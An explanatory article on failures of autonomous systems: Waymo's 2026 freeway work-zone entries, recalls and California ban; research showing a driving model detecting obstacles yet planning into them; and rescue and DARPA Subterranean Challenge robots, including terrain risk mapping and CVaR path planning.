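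Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the Phoenix cars had not recognised the closure signs. It gave two possible reasons for the Bay Area entries, joined by "and/or": the software was "inappropriately prioritizing" the need to avoid other hazards, or it had failed to recognise the work zone. The "and/or" leaves open how many of the seven cars had recognised the zone. This matters for the remedy, because a car that mistakes a work zone for an ordinary road needs better detection, while one that recognises the zone and enters it to avoid another hazard needs a different priority order.

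A designer might understandably rank a work zone below other freeway hazards. A lorry drifting into the car's lane can cause a crash within a second or two, while the space behind a row of cones is often empty. Swerving through the cones may then be the best option, but it is a terrible one if people are working there, perhaps hidden behind a truck. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that on a ride in May the car "sped up" when there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance.

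The software in Waymo's June remedy was better at recognising work zones, ranked them higher against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made more use of remote assistance, in which people at a distance advise a car. Making all these changes at once is prudent if the aim is to prevent another entry into a work zone, but it makes it harder to learn which of them worked.

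Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but the Bay Area was still waiting on 30 July, when Barmann (2026) wrote in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the cars would return to its freeways within days. The table shows each change alongside the entries that followed. The figures for October and November come from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

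| Waymo's change | Next known entries into closed lanes |
|---|---|
| April: freeway restrictions until it had improved the response to closures | Seven cars on 18 May |
| June: new software, new priority order, more advance information and remote assistance | Eight cars between 1 October and 6 November |
| 6 November: narrower permitted conditions | Three cars on 9 November |
| 11 November: no driverless passenger trips on freeways | None reported by 30 November |

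The third change lasted three days. It limited the conditions in which the cars were permitted to drive, to reduce their exposure to closed lanes, according to Shepardson in *ウェイモのリコール、通行止め車線への進入11件が理由*, a Reuters report in Japanese. The lanes the cars entered on 9 November were marked off with cones. As with the floods, keeping cars away from a hazard works only where the company knows about it in advance.

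The June software clearly did not prevent enough work-zone entries, but whether it helped at all is harder to judge. Thirteen cars entered work zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and eleven did in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, which is about the same rate. However, Waymo had added freeway service in Miami and Austin since the spring, so the cars may have met more closures in the autumn, and the software may have prevented many entries.

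The entries were also strongly clustered. If the eight autumn cases include the three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, as the dates suggest, then 18 of the 24 known entries happened on four days. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, and most will get past a confusing row of cones without trouble. But Waymo's cars run the same software, so a layout that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. In a busy fleet, one misread closure can put several cars among the workers in a single night. If Waymo noticed the first car's mistake quickly enough, it could warn the others.

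### California's ban

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited two incidents when it acted, including the one on Route 101 near Burlingame. The other took place on 6 November on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where highway patrol cars were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that holds back the vehicles behind it. A Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down.

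On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after the corrections made following the May incidents. The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

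Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in all its markets on the same day. It has continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). This is a sensible way to collect evidence if the specialists are better supervised than Uber's operator was in Tempe.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, and each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns the closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

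The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, it followed a collision in which a Waymo first obeyed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume that an officer who has just disappeared behind a van is still there and that the last instruction still applies. Waymo finished updating the software for this case on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

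### When a model registers an obstacle and hits it anyway

People outside the company can't tell from a recall report whether a car failed to recognise a hazard or gave it too little weight. Researchers with access to a driving model can test this directly, as Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) did with NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*. The model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Waymo's cars run different software, so the experiment can't explain what they did, but it does show that a driving model can recognise a hazard and still give it too little weight.

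The researchers built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether there was a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 m ahead. When the obstacle was there, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it at the first six sites, and 65.0% at six new ones.

To test whether the model had detected the obstacle, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of the camera images. The classifier scored 0.998 at distinguishing scenes with an obstacle from empty ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 m away, the model planned a path into the obstacle. Most of the paths in the 8 m scenes slowed almost to a stop, but too late. The classifier's success shows that the model contained information about the obstacle, but not that the model used it.

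The planned speed depended mostly on how fast the car had been going. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the distance it planned to travel about ten times as much as blanking out the cameras did. The model's written reasoning had even less effect. In one test, turning a stopped vehicle broadside across the lane raised the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 m.

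A bad plan does no harm if the next one corrects it in time, so Cercola and colleagues also let the model replan as the car moved through scenes reconstructed from real drives. In 24 of these scenes, the vehicle ahead stopped and the car had to brake. In 13 of the 24, the car slowed a little but still hit the stopped vehicle. When the vehicle ahead kept moving, the car never hit it.

They then gave the obstacle more influence without retraining the model. While the model was generating a path, they added a penalty for any part of the path that went beyond a safe stopping distance:

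d_safe = d − ℓ − L − b

Here d is the distance to the centre of the obstacle, ℓ is half the obstacle's length, L is the distance from the car's rear axle to its front bumper, and b is a safety margin. The formula never gives a value below 1 m. For an obstacle 4 m long whose centre is 20 m away, with L = 4 m and b = 2 m, the penalty begins at 20 − 2 − 4 − 2 = 12 m.

When the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit it fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the first sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. At the first sites, the remaining contacts all came in scenes with the obstacle at 8 m, where a car or truck left no room to stop. In the 24 reconstructed scenes, collisions fell from 13 to none, so the model could already generate a safe stop.

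A real car would not have the obstacle's exact position. When the researchers estimated it from the model's internal representation, 11.7% of the paths at the new sites still ran into the obstacle, which is nearly as good as the result with the exact position. But this version did not work in a second simulator with different graphics. Even after they retrained the estimator there, it was better at distinguishing vehicles from empty road than stopped vehicles from moving ones. A car that braked for moving traffic would have the same problem with false alarms that led Uber to delay its braking.

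All the hazards in these tests were simulated, because human drivers usually avoid approaching a stationary obstacle in their lane at speed, and recordings of real driving contain very few examples. A model with this fault can therefore still do well on recorded driving, since the situations that would reveal it barely affect the average score. The tests expose the fault by using pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard and measuring how much the plan changes. Waymo could run the same kind of test with floodwater, cones or a school bus.

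### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's main reply to its critics also relies on averages. The company claims that, over the miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel, they have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, which is some independent support for a favourable trend. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company had also put more cars on the road.

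If the 95% is roughly right, it is a strong reason to avoid broad restrictions. Someone who can't take a Waymo may take a human-driven taxi instead, which on these figures would be twenty times as likely to have a serious crash on the same trip. The freeway ban doesn't affect Waymo's service on surface streets, so it removes only part of this benefit.

Serious crashes are rare, so even a large fleet may have only a few. Suppose Waymo's cars had two serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 40. That is a 95% reduction, but there could easily have been one or five crashes by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 82% to about 99%. Even an 82% reduction would be very good for Waymo.

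The choice of human drivers for comparison is a larger source of doubt. They should be driving on similar roads, in similar weather and at similar times of day, and many of their minor crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo can also lower its crash rate without improving its driving by keeping its cars off roads that may flood, so a fair comparison must leave out human crashes on those roads too. Most of Waymo's miles probably come from city streets, since passengers could not use freeways until November 2025. The overall figure is therefore weak evidence about safety on freeways, and even weaker evidence about safety in freeway work zones.

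A much lower average crash rate is compatible with very bad performance in a rare situation. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs past a work zone, and that human drivers have the same crash rate everywhere. Waymo's cars have 5% of that rate on ordinary roads but a hundred times that rate near work zones. Their average, as a fraction of the human rate, is

0.9999 × 0.05 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.06

The cars would still have 94% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, because the extra danger near work zones would reduce their advantage by only one percentage point. A passenger on a typical trip should care mostly about the overall crash rate, but a road worker who is in work zones every night should care about the rate there.

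None of the eleven entries into closed freeway lanes in the autumn led to a collision, so they had no effect on the crash rate. This is only partly reassuring, because if each entry had a one-in-four chance of causing a collision, eleven in a row without one would still happen about 4% of the time (0.75¹¹ ≈ 0.04). The record can rule out a risk much higher than one in four per entry, but not a risk of 10%. It is also weaker evidence than eleven separate cases would be, because several of the cars entered the same closure on the same day.

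The most useful figure for the DMV's decision would be the number of entries per closure encountered, alongside the same figure for human drivers, who also drive into work zones. Eleven entries in 100 closures would be alarming, but eleven in 100,000 might be a lower rate than human drivers'.

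## Rescue robots at real disasters: what the operator could not see

The person driving a rescue robot can reason about things its designers never listed, but is usually outside the rubble and knows only what the robot's sensors send back. Uber's operator in Tempe could have looked up from her phone and seen the woman through the windscreen. The operator of a robot in a collapsed building has no such view, and often can't notice a hazard that the robot doesn't measure.

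### The World Trade Center, 2001

The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue followed the attack of 11 September 2001. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes the first ten days, when Murphy led one of the four robot teams. The teams used robots to search eight voids in the rubble for survivors and for ways down to the basement, where survivors were most likely to be. Most of the voids were less than a metre wide, and some were still burning. A camera on a pole could see about 2 m into a void, while the robots routinely went in 5 to 20 m.

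The teams mostly used two shoebox-sized models designed for inspecting ducts and pipes. Each sent colour video and sound to its operator along a cable. Neither had a temperature probe, a tilt sensor or any way to measure how far it had travelled. In one void a robot shed a rubber track, probably because the heat had softened it, and the search stopped until someone brought a replacement. Everyone knew the rubble was hot, but the operator had no temperature reading to show whether this void was too hot for the track.

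On another shift, a crane uncovered three tunnels, and the team had 20 minutes to explore them before the crane resumed work. The operators chose the Solem, a larger, faster robot that sent its video by radio. The radio link became intermittent and then failed completely after seven minutes, while the robot was on its way back. The team tried to pull the robot out by its safety rope, but the rope broke, and they never recovered it. Choosing a faster robot was reasonable, since a slow one might have seen very little in 20 minutes, but nobody had tested the Solem's radio link in that rubble.

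Murphy also summarises an analysis of the robots' videotapes. An average run lasted only 6 minutes 44 seconds. Something blocked the camera's view for 18% of that time (about 73 seconds), often the loose paper that filled the voids. For 8.9% of the time (about 36 seconds), the robot was either stuck with its belly on debris or in the wrong configuration for the terrain. Operators spent about 10% of the time (40 seconds) adjusting the headlights, although they knew that the camera corrected its own brightness and cancelled the effect. They told the researchers that they were trying anything to get a better view. These three periods may overlap.

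The camera also gave no sense of depth and showed nothing to the sides, so robots often got trapped against obstacles just outside the picture. Murphy attributes the operators' errors mainly to poor interfaces and the limits of human perception. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from reviewing a handful of runs afterwards. *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response* (Casper and Murphy, 2003) drew 17 findings from the same disaster and relies on the same kind of review. Nobody compared different screens or cameras, so the figures can't show how many errors a better interface would have prevented.

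In the most serious known error, rescuers missed human remains that were visible on camera. A robot filmed three sets of remains inside a hollow steel beam. Rescue team members watched the video repeatedly at the site but identified only one set, a torso, probably in part because they were exhausted. Firefighters in Florida noticed the other two when they reviewed the tape later. One scene isn't enough to estimate how often rescuers miss victims, and a living person might have been easier to find because they could move or call out.

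### The Pike River mine, 2010

On 19 November 2010, a methane explosion in New Zealand's Pike River coal mine left 29 men underground and cut off the readings from every gas sensor. Rescuers could not safely go in without knowing whether the air was explosive and anything was still burning. Four days later, the army sent a bomb-disposal robot with gas-testing equipment into the access tunnel. The robot stopped after about 550 m, probably because water got into it.

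The mine used high-pressure water to cut its coal, yet the risk assessments apparently did not ensure that the robot was waterproof, according to Price, in *Army robot short-circuits*. Nobody had planned to use these robots in a coal mine, and their crews had to adapt them within days, which makes the omission easier to understand. But water was routine in this mine, and someone who worked there could have pointed it out in advance.

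A second army robot went in on 24 November and failed at 800 m. The crew restored power to the first one, which reached 1,050 m before it failed again. At 2:37 that afternoon, a second explosion shook the mine, and the police moved from rescue to recovery, according to RNZ's *Robots in the Pike River Mine*.

On the night of 25 November, a robot belonging to an Australian water company got much further, reaching a loader that an escaping miner had abandoned at 1,570 m. It turned back after confirming that the air in the tunnel was normal. The mine exploded again on 26 and 28 November. The gas reading may have been accurate, because fresh air was flowing through the tunnel while the coal further in continued to give off methane. Anyone interpreting the reading needed to know where the air came from, which a better gas sensor in the same place would not have shown.

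The breakdowns probably led to no deaths. Mines-rescue staff had already concluded on 20 November that survivors were only a remote possibility, and experts later agreed that nobody could have entered safely in the days after the first explosion. But when the first robot went in, its crew could not be certain of either point.

### Quince at Fukushima, 2011

Radio signals did not reach the Japanese robot Quince inside the reactor buildings of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, so it trailed a cable. On 20 October 2011, it climbed through the unit 2 building to survey radiation where the plant's operator, TEPCO, planned to install equipment. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Quince measured up to 40 millisieverts per hour. At that rate, a worker would receive 20 millisieverts, a common limit on average annual occupational exposure, in half an hour.

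On the way back, the cable that the operators needed to communicate with Quince snagged, and the robot got stuck on the third floor. Communication failed only later, according to Asahi Asia & Japan Watch's *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor*.

TEPCO's later Quince robots had automatic cable winders. In August 2012, Nuclear Engineering International described an operator's screen with seven camera views, including one of the winder, and a display of how much cable the robot had let out. These let the operator monitor the cable. A camera on the robot still can't show a cable caught around a corner two floors below, but the operator may get a warning if the robot drives back and the winder takes in no cable. However, an operator watching seven views has less attention for each.

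At Fukushima there is usually time to stop when the view fails. In September 2024, TEPCO halted an extendable robot called Telesco because of a problem with the images from two of its four cameras, just as it was about to clip off a fragment of melted fuel weighing less than 3 grams. ABC News' *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample* reports that the robot needed about a week to reach the fuel and another to come out. Years after the meltdown, losing a few more weeks was much better than working among obstacles with an incomplete view. In a rescue, stopping like this could take up all the time a trapped person has left.

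### How often field robots fail

These losses fit a broader record of unreliability. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) examined 44 failures from 13 studies of robots in urban search and rescue and military work. The robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours before failing, depending on what counted as a failure. Common problems included unstable control systems, limited radio range in cities, and bodies built and tested for too narrow a range of conditions. When operators made errors, they more often carried out the right intention badly (a slip) than formed the wrong intention.

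A year later, *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on 10 studies and 15 models of ground robot. One study followed 13 robots in regular use over two years. The robots averaged 8 hours between failures and were available for work less than half the time.

If failures came at a constant rate, one every 6 to 20 hours, a seven-minute run would have only a 0.6% to 2% chance of failure. The World Trade Center robots failed far more often. They spent about an hour in the rubble, just under seven minutes in each of eight voids, and in that time one robot jammed a piece of metal in its track, another shed a track and the Solem disappeared. Three failures are too few to give a precise rate, but they suggest that an average from regular use and field tests is a poor guide to a collapsed building, where heat, debris and lost radio contact occur together.

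Carlson also reports that, in two of the studies, operators could repair two-thirds of the failures in the field. But if a robot fails in a void, they have to retrieve it first, which is one reason Murphy recommends that every rescue robot have at least a safety rope.

### When delay can cost a life

In driving, the main reason to pay attention to a hazard is that the car might kill someone. A rescue robot is often expendable, and the people in danger are usually those it hasn't reached. After the first robot failed at Pike River, CRASAR, the research centre that had coordinated the New York robots, argued in *Pike River Mine robots fails* (2010) that a robot can fail in many ways but a single success could save 29 lives. A robot may also do most of its job before it is lost. In 2015, a snake-like robot at Fukushima examined 14 of its 18 planned points before operators lost control of it,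 according to IBTimes UK's *Hitachi GE robot snake in Fukushima Daiichi*.

Losing a robot does more harm if it stops in the only passage. Scoop's *Further Robots Recovered* describes two of the robots that workers removed from the Pike River tunnel in 2020. One weighed 290 kg, and the other weighed 1,200 kg and was 2.4 m long. Nothing suggests that they blocked a rescue, but either would have filled a typical void at the World Trade Center. Inquirer News' *Robot probes show Japan reactor cleanup worse than expected* reports that when another Fukushima robot broke down on debris in 2017, its operators left it where it would not obstruct a later probe. Weight also matters while a robot is moving, because a 4.5 kg robot is less likely than a 290 kg one to bring rubble down on someone.

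The earlier rule, to leave something out when p × H < D + F, can account for these harms. Suppose an operator is deciding whether to spend five minutes checking the cable before going further. Here p is the chance that the check would save the robot, H is the harm from losing it, and D is the harm from the delay. For simplicity, assume the check never produces a false alarm, so F is zero.

The numbers in this example are invented. The void has a 5% chance of containing a survivor whom the search could save, and that person's chance of living falls by 0.1 percentage points per minute. If the rescuers value a life at $10 million, each minute of delay costs 0.05 × 0.001 × $10 million = $500. A new robot costs $20,000, bringing in a spare takes an hour, and the check has a 4% chance of preventing a loss. Once nobody expects survivors, a minute of delay costs only $20 in wages.

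| Situation | Cost of losing the robot (H) | Expected loss without the check (p × H) | Cost of the check (D) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivor possible; a spare can get past the lost robot | $50,000 | $2,000 | $2,500 | Skip the check |
| Survivor possible; the lost robot blocks the passage for four more hours | $170,000 | $6,800 | $2,500 | Check |
| No survivors expected; a spare can get past | $21,200 | $848 | $100 | Check |

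In the first case, most of the loss is the hour spent waiting for a spare, not the price of the robot. A team with a second robot ready at the entrance could therefore skip even more checks. The World Trade Center teams found that rescuers valued minutes similarly and walked away from robots that took too long to start. The teams kept the robots powered up and got the time from a request to the first image below two minutes.

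The answer depends heavily on the chance of a survivor. If it were 1% instead of 5%, a minute would cost $100. In the first situation, the check would then cost $500 and the expected loss without it would be $1,040, so checking would be better. At a real disaster, nobody knows this chance accurately, and rescuers may be reluctant to lower their estimate while families are waiting. They can at least use the calculation to see which assumption the decision depends on.

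### What a human operator adds

Murphy's account gives good evidence that people catch some of what a robot misses. At the World Trade Center, a second person handled the cable while the operator drove. The handler pulled the cable an average of 7.75 times per run to prevent tangles and 9.25 times to help the robot climb or go deeper. When the Solem flipped over, the team turned it upright by pulling on its safety rope. The robot had no program for any of this. The person holding the line could feel its tension, which gave them information that did not come through the camera.

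People can also help before a run begins by looking at a void, asking the previous shift about it and choosing a robot that fits. A miner at Pike River could have warned the army about water. This help relies on knowledge of the place that an operator would not have gained by watching the video for longer.

A human in the loop is a much weaker safeguard against missed hazards when that person depends entirely on the robot's sensors. An operator watching a clear picture of a tunnel can't see water reaching a circuit board, and one watching a corridor at Fukushima can't see a cable catching behind the robot. More training helps only if it teaches operators to suspect hazards the sensors don't show. Staff who advise driverless taxis remotely have the same limitation.

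The missed remains require a different remedy, because the camera had recorded them. A fresh viewer found them on the same tape, so rested staff with time to replay the video might have found them at the site. Software could also have marked parts of the image for a person to examine. A year before the attack, researchers had demonstrated a program that searched for skin colour, heat, movement and changes in colour, but they couldn't readily transfer it to the available robots. Searching for heat would have been useless in rubble that hot, as the teams found when they tried thermal cameras. Searching for skin colour would probably have helped little with burned remains under grey dust.

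Murphy concluded in 2004 that full autonomy was unrealistic for rescue robots and undesirable in the near term, partly because rescuers did not trust it. The evidence from New York suggests that keeping a person in control was sensible, although the most useful help often came from the person holding the cable.

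## Autonomous robots underground: reducing terrain to a risk map

Unlike the rescue robots in New York, most robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge had no cable. They spent long periods out of contact, so they had to judge the ground for themselves. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition over three years at a cost of $82 million.

### One supervisor and 40 objects

In 2019 the teams competed in mine tunnels, and in 2020 they competed in a nuclear power plant that had never gone into service. DARPA canceled the cave event because of the pandemic. The final, held in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021, combined all three kinds of terrain.

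*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules of the deciding run. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including backpacks, mobile phones, gas-filled rooms and mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and reported within 5 m of its true position. Each team could submit only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing.

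*UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) reports that only one person, the supervisor, could communicate with the robots, and that the crew could handle them only in a staging area. Radio signals don't carry far through rock. Robinson (2022) explains in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* that robots could drop radio relays to extend the network deeper into the course. Beyond the last relay, they worked alone. The winning team, CERBERUS, let its robots explore for 5 to 13 minutes at a time before they had to turn back. DARPA also hid machinery in the course that closed a passage after a robot had gone through.

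CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency, both scored 23 points. DARPA broke the tie in favour of CERBERUS because it had scored its last point earlier in its run. MARBLE came third with 18, according to NCCR Robotics' *CERBERUS team wins the DARPA SubT Challenge Final Event*.

*Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams et al., 2023) explains why CSIRO missed 17 objects. Its robots never passed nine of them, and passed three without detecting them. They detected the other five, but either the data didn't reach the base in time or the readings were too vague to give a position. More than half of the misses happened because no robot got there, so crossing difficult ground mattered at least as much as recognising objects.

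CSIRO also gained by leaving a variable out. Its robots had searched for phones by sending out Bluetooth signals, but these interfered with the team's radio network, so the team removed the Bluetooth search and relied on the phones' WiFi signals. In the final, it detected two phones that it couldn't locate precisely enough to score. Bluetooth might have helped with those, but a weak network would have put every report at risk.

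### From laser points to a path

A robot can't plan a route through millions of laser measurements in real time, so its software reduces them in stages to a map with one risk score per cell. One example is STEP (Stochastic Traversability Evaluation and Planning), the planner used by another finalist, Team CoSTAR, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory led. Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *STEP*, and Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023) extended it in a paper with the same main title.

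The robot starts with lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their return. Each returning pulse gives a point in space, and the software merges the points from the last few moments into a point cloud, correcting for the robot's movement. Dust also reflects pulses, so a thick cloud of it can look like a solid obstacle. A filter that deletes isolated points removes some of the dust, but it may also remove a thin cable. The mapping software in *Elevation Mapping for Locomotion and Navigation using GPU* (2022) traces the path of each laser beam, so it can clear dust from the map once a later beam passes through the place where the dust was.

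Next, the software separates the ground from everything else. This is harder underground than on a road because a low ceiling or a wall can look like ground when the real floor is out of sight. In one narrow cave opening at the final, the floor sloped up while the ceiling sloped down, which caused problems for this step.

The software then builds an elevation map by dividing the ground into a grid and storing one height for each cell. It updates each height with a running average that gives recent measurements more weight. A space 100 m long, 100 m wide and 10 m high contains 100 million blocks with 10 cm sides, but an elevation map of it needs only a million heights.

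The map stores one height per cell, so it can't represent both a bridge and the floor beneath it. CSIRO's software checked that the robot would fit under overhangs. It could also store several layers of ground, but other parts of the system didn't yet fully use them. A ramp to an upper level could therefore look like an obstacle from below and a route from above. When a passage seemed to have changed, the software couldn't determine whether something had closed it or the robot was just seeing it from a new angle.

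Averaging can also hide small objects. Suppose a steel rail rises 15 cm above the floor, and half the points in a cell fall on the rail and half on the floor. If the software treats all of them as ground, it will record a height of about 7.5 cm, where there is no surface.

The software calculates slope, step height and roughness from the heights. For example, five cells in a row, each 10 cm wide, might have heights of 0, 2, 4, 19 and 21 cm. The largest step between neighbours is 15 cm. The best-fitting straight line rises 5.9 cm per cell, a slope of about 31 degrees. The heights typically differ from that line by about 3 cm, which is a measure of roughness. A smooth ramp with the same slope would have steps of only 5.9 cm and no roughness. CoSTAR's wheeled robot had 10 cm of ground clearance, so its software would have to rule out the 15 cm step, but the ramp would pass the step test.

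STEP loosens these limits for distant ground to avoid false alarms, because detecting a 10 cm step from 100 m away would require the robot to know its orientation to within 0.06 degrees. The robot can check the ground again when it gets closer.

A robot can learn little about what the ground is made of from its shape. A loose boulder can have the same slope and step height as a fixed one, and flat mud can look like a concrete floor. Dixit and colleagues partly solve this problem by using the strength of the laser's return, which is low for mud and water. They describe the resulting classification as coarse and propose adding a camera.

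STEP combines the separate risks, such as collision, tipping over and slipping, into a weighted average for each cell. A search algorithm then finds the path that minimises the total risk plus a penalty for length, and a more detailed planner works out how the robot can follow it. By this stage, a risk score of 5 could represent mud or a slope. The path search works without that distinction, but it matters for how the robot should cross. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that STEP assesses the ground in the same way at every speed.

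### Drops that the sensor can't see

A wall reflects laser pulses, but a hole may return nothing. From a distance, the near edge of a drop hides what is below it, so the robot detects floor and then a gap. The gap might be a cliff, a flight of stairs, deep water or just a patch that the laser hasn't reached yet.

CSIRO's software fills such gaps with "virtual surfaces". Where the robot has seen empty space but not what lies beneath it, the map stores the lowest height the robot has seen down to. The planner treats this surface as passable at first, so the robot moves closer for a better look. The surface follows the sensor's line of sight over the edge of the drop, so it slopes down at arctan(h/d) when the sensor is at height h above the floor and distance d from the edge. With the sensor at 0.8 m, the slope is 11 degrees from 4 m away and 39 degrees from 1 m away. A robot with a slope limit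 of 35 degrees would reject the surface about 1.1 m before the edge. CSIRO's tracked robots moved at 1.2 m/s and updated their local map five times a second, so one of them would have about four updates to stop.

The four-legged Spot robots that CSIRO bought from Boston Dynamics came with their own terrain map. If a Spot on a platform could see the floor below but not the stairs leading down to it, the map extended the lower floor up to the platform. The stairs then looked like a sheer drop, and the robot would not go near enough to find them. CSIRO instead fed data from Spot's cameras into its own mapping software, and in the final its Spots climbed and descended stairs while out of radio contact.

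STEP waits for more evidence before classifying a gap in the laser data. When a robot turned a corner into a new room, the laser hadn't yet covered the floor, and early versions of the test reported drops everywhere. Dixit and colleagues therefore mark a gap as a drop only if nothing blocks the view and the robot has scanned it from sufficiently different positions. If the surrounding points also reflect weakly, the software classifies the gap as water. This reduces false alarms, but the robot has to keep moving while it collects the evidence, which is safe only if it has enough well before it reaches the edge.

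Caution about unseen ground can also keep a robot from using passable routes. One of CERBERUS's robots reached a long staircase whose lower part was outside its lidar's field of view, and its software could not plan a way down until the supervisor told it where to go. The team's conservative settings also ruled out a shorter staircase that the robot could have managed.

### Averaging over the worst outcomes

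A robot's estimate of a cell's cost is uncertain because its sensors are noisy and it doesn't know exactly where it is. A planner that uses only the average cost will accept a small chance of disaster if the cell is usually easy to cross. Fan and colleagues use conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead, a measure that comes from finance. It is the average cost over the worst outcomes:

CVaR_α(R) = the minimum over z of z + E[max(R − z, 0)] / (1 − α)

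R is the uncertain cost, E is the expected value, and α is the fraction of the distribution to ignore. If α is 0.9, CVaR is the average cost over the worst tenth of outcomes.

Suppose a cell costs 1 with probability 0.95 and 20 with probability 0.05. Its mean cost is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95. The worst tenth consists of the 5% of cases that cost 20 and another 5% that cost 1, so the CVaR is (0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 1)/0.1 = 10.5. With z = 1, the formula also gives 1 + (0.05 × 19)/0.1 = 10.5. If a neighbouring cell always costs 3, a planner that minimises the mean will cross the first cell, while one that minimises CVaR will cross the neighbour.

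Now suppose the neighbouring cell lies under loose rock, which has a 5% chance of falling and wrecking the robot, at a cost of 100. If the planner's model included this risk, the cell's CVaR would be (0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 3)/0.1 = 51.5. But Dixit and colleagues say that STEP makes no predictions about moving hazards, so a robot using it can't avoid falling debris or allow for rubble that suddenly shifts under it. The planner would still calculate a CVaR of 3. Raising α to 0.99 wouldn't change that figure, because in the planner's model even the worst hundredth of outcomes costs 3, so being more careful about the modelled risks would send the robot under the rock.

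CVaR can also underestimate a risk that the planner does model. To save time, STEP assumes that costs follow a normal distribution, which reduces the calculation to

CVaR = μ + σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / (1 − α)

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The cell that costs 1 or 20 has a standard deviation of 4.14. For the worst tenth, the formula gives 9.2, not far below the true 10.5. For the worst twentieth it gives 10.5, when the true figure is 20. Real cells combine several risks, which should bring their costs closer to a normal distribution than in this extreme example.

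STEP also assumes that the risks are independent, which is doubtful because mud makes a steep slope more slippery. If two equally weighted risks have the same standard deviation and always rise and fall together, treating them as independent underestimates the spread of their average by about 29%. These shortcuts are defensible because they make the planner fast. The whole terrain assessment typically needs about one processor core.

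Fan and colleagues tested different values of α on 50 random simulated maps. With α near zero, the robot took shorter paths, and with α = 0.95, it made long detours around uncertain ground. In an abandoned subway, a high α closed off narrow openings and enlarged the obstacles on the map. Too much caution is therefore a problem here, as it was for Uber, which delayed its braking because of false alarms, but the robot loses access to places instead of getting hit from behind. If the robot is trapped, STEP can gradually lower α until the robot finds a way out.

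In a lava tube in California, a Spot using STEP walked 420 m in 24 minutes and reached every goal. This shows that the method works on rough natural ground, but not how much CVaR contributed, because no planner using the mean was run for comparison. The final adds little evidence. CoSTAR brought eight robots, but *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports that only one of the team's runs went as intended. In the last round, the robots' internal locomotion systems failed, which could not have been predicted from a map of the terrain.

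### How the teams lost their robots

The two top teams had two practice runs of 30 minutes before the deciding run. Kottege and colleagues and Tranzatto and colleagues report these losses:

| Run | Robot | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Practice 1 | CSIRO, Spot "Bluey" | Fell while crossing train tracks in the first 10 minutes |
| Practice 1 | CERBERUS, four-legged ANYmal | Caught a foot in a railway track; its motors drew too much current and it shut down |
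| Practice 2 | CSIRO, Spot "Bingo" | Slipped on the train tracks after about 8 minutes |
| Practice 2 | CSIRO, tracked robot "Rat" | Stopped with a suspected motor fault |
| Practice 2 | CSIRO, drone | Crashed after sucking in debris |
| Final | CSIRO, Bingo | Fell in the cave section after 22 minutes |
| Final | CSIRO, Rat | Lost a track while turning over a mine rail after about 28 minutes |
| Final | CSIRO, Bluey | Fell after about 40 minutes |

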